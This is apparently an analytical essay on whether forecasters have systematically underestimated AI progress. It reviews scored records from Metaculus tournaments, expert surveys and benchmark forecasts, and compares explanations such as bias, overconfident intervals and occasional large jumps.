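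A shared trend excuses repeated underestimates only if the forecasts were made before anyone could see the trend. Once forecasters learn that progress is fast, they should raise their medians until the next outcome is as likely to fall below the median as above it. If they do this properly, an underestimate in one round doesn't make an underestimate in the next more likely, even if the same trend drives both results. The fairest count therefore uses successive forecasts, each made after the previous result was known. Chinchilla and Minerva count as one round because both tested forecasts from September 2021, and so do Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, because both tested the same survey. The olympiad forecasts were made before GPT-4 came out, so they could not take its results into account.

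That leaves about five successive rounds, and several of them contain errors in both directions. Some forecasters slightly overestimated scores on MATH after Minerva, and survey respondents overestimated scores on FrontierMath after o3.

Progress has also been slower than some forecasters expected. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from around 25% to about 15%. The next surprises were models that exceeded expectations. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* treats the first of these, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, as a fairly small reason to change one's mind, since some models are bound to be large jumps. Opus 4.6 was stronger evidence because it exceeded expectations that had already risen.

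Ajeya Cotra's forecasting errors also changed direction. She had overestimated progress on most benchmarks in 2025. In January 2026 she forecast that METR's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she raised her guess to over 100 hours. But the 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the argument that her first forecast was too low depended partly on other evidence, such as agents writing a working web browser.

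### Records that nobody picked for surprise

A fairer test starts with every question in a tournament, whatever the results. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 AI questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. The resulting tournament offered prize money and covered benchmark records, computing power, the number of new papers in parts of machine learning, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023.

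Prieto found each outcome's percentile in the final Metaculus forecast. With unbiased, well-calibrated forecasts, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. Over all 69 questions they were consistent with an even spread, so the pooled record showed no bias. But the pool mixed errors in opposite directions, since forecasters underestimated benchmark records and overestimated computing power and paper counts. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though this could be chance.

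This is better evidence of a bias on benchmarks than the nine releases are, because nobody chose the questions for their results. Prieto also saw no obvious common cause behind the biggest misses, and none seemed to come from a paper breaking the record the day before a deadline. Still, the significance tests treated each question as a separate observation, which overstates the evidence if one model set several records.

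The overestimates are less informative about AI. The largest errors on computing power probably arose because shortages after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners raised the price of graphics chips. Some questions concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

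The tournament forecasts were inaccurate, averaging 0.701 on Metaculus's adjusted log score, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. On this scale, spreading probability evenly over the whole range scores 0, and better forecasts score higher. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their outcomes were known. Top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 on 11 numerical questions in an earlier Metaculus set, from late 2019 and early 2020. Prieto found no bias over the 34 resolved questions in that set, but there were too few questions to check benchmarks separately.

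Other Metaculus forecasts don't show a general tendency to underestimate progress. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) looked at 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a certain date. The median forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the questions were independent, there would be a 2.5% chance of so few happening. Dillon warned that they probably weren't independent, because a slowdown would affect many of them at once. Sometimes a record stood because nobody seemed to have tried to beat it.

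On 16 numerical questions, Dillon found that progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight. Only two outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where well-calibrated forecasts would put about eight. If the questions were independent, the chance of two or fewer would be about 1 in 480. These forecasters did not consistently lean towards fast or slow progress, but they were far too confident in their numbers.

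Metaculus (2023) published a review of its own AI record after a critic said its accuracy was near chance. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. On 88 numerical questions, the community had a continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier score over every possible threshold, of 0.096, against 0.172 for an even spread of probability. The forecasts were therefore informative, though these scores don't show which way the errors went. In a simulation, even perfectly calibrated forecasts would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation assumed independent outcomes, and surprises that affected many questions at once would make the score vary more.

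Scored expert surveys are rarer. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked what machine-learning researchers had predicted for 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing Python code. Their forecasts implied that about nine of the tasks would be feasible by February 2023, and Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten by then. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21 in one edition of the analysis and 0.19 in another. In the edition that gave 0.21, the score would have been worse if every predicted wait had been 1.5 times as long (0.27) or 1.5 times shorter (0.29).

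Despite that overall balance, the results again differed between tasks. AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at text and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics. Three of the ten achieved tasks were kinds of question answering and a fourth was writing code, so advances in language models probably settled several of them together. Deciding which tasks had been achieved also required judgement, and Levermore gave a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the total.

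The wording of a survey question can shift the median forecast. The 2016 respondents gave a median of ten years when asked when AI would have an even chance of producing a top-forty song, but gave 27.5% when asked how likely this was within ten years. The same group can therefore look biased towards slow progress on one version of a question and unbiased on the other.

Researchers have moved their forecasts earlier for some tasks and later for others. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a 2019 survey gave earlier dates than the 2016 one for 13 of 18 milestones. But the median date for AI to beat the best humans at the game Angry Birds moved from 2020 to 2022, and AI still hadn't done it by February 2023.

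Few analyses group AI evidence by its source. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) does so for the data that forecasters extrapolate from, but not for their errors. Of the 71 measurements in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, so a flaw in its tasks could bias many forecasts in the same direction. A change of test can also make a correct forecast look too low. Across seven models measured on both versions of METR's tasks, Costa found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one.

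### What the next round could show

If forecasters persistently underestimate AI progress, most of the next outcomes would exceed their median forecasts, including on benchmarks settled by different models. Raising every forecast moderately would then improve accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute supports this interpretation of its expert panel's forecasts, citing GPT-5.2's result and the earlier misses on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

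The 2025 survey is evidence against such a bias, at least for people who already expect rapid progress. Respondents who thought machines would do every task better than humans by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts. If the survey's forecasts had generally been much too low, these respondents should have been more accurate than the others. Epoch AI found that they were slightly less accurate, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

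Part of the error may also come from a real acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that a forecast made in September 2024 by extending the trend in model capabilities would have been slightly too low. Forecasters who extended a straight line could therefore have underestimated progress without being reluctant to believe it would be fast.

If forecasters' intervals are too narrow, too many outcomes in the next round will fall outside them in both directions, and forecasters should widen the intervals without raising their medians. Dillon's 16 questions fit this explanation well. So do the overestimates in the AI Progress Tournament, where outcomes below the median were more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. The 2025 survey fits it less well, since 77% of its 80% intervals contained the outcome.

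If weak effort or a poor interface caused the underestimates, well-paid forecasters with flexible tools should have done better. The higher scores on Metaculus's earlier set of questions may reflect this, although the questions were different. Prize money did not prevent low scores in the later tournament, and questions with more forecasters did not get better forecasts. In 2021, Samotsvety had good pay and a better tool but still expected slower progress on MATH than the Hypermind crowd did. Better pay and tools may help forecasters set the width of their distributions, but they probably would not have prevented the largest errors.

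Finally, forecasts may be mostly sound, with a few large shocks accounting for the worst errors. Suppose that each year a benchmark record has a 20% chance of jumping 30 points, and otherwise rises by 0 to 10 points, with every amount equally likely. The median rise is 6.25 points and the average is 10. A forecaster who always predicts the median will be too low half the time, and their forecasts will be 3.75 points too low on average. The sign test would show no bias, but a list of memorable releases would contain only the jumps.

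If occasional breakthroughs explain the past underestimates, the next round of forecasts should have mostly small errors in both directions and perhaps one large underestimate. A single large underestimate would therefore not show whether the cause was a breakthrough or bias. Bias would be the better explanation if forecasts were modestly too low on many benchmarks and different models settled the questions.

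The evidence so far suggests that forecasters systematically underestimated AI progress, but mainly in benchmark forecasts made before 2023. Since then they have sometimes overcorrected, and raising the 2025 forecasts for SWE-bench Verified by a fixed amount based on the early misses would have made them less accurate.
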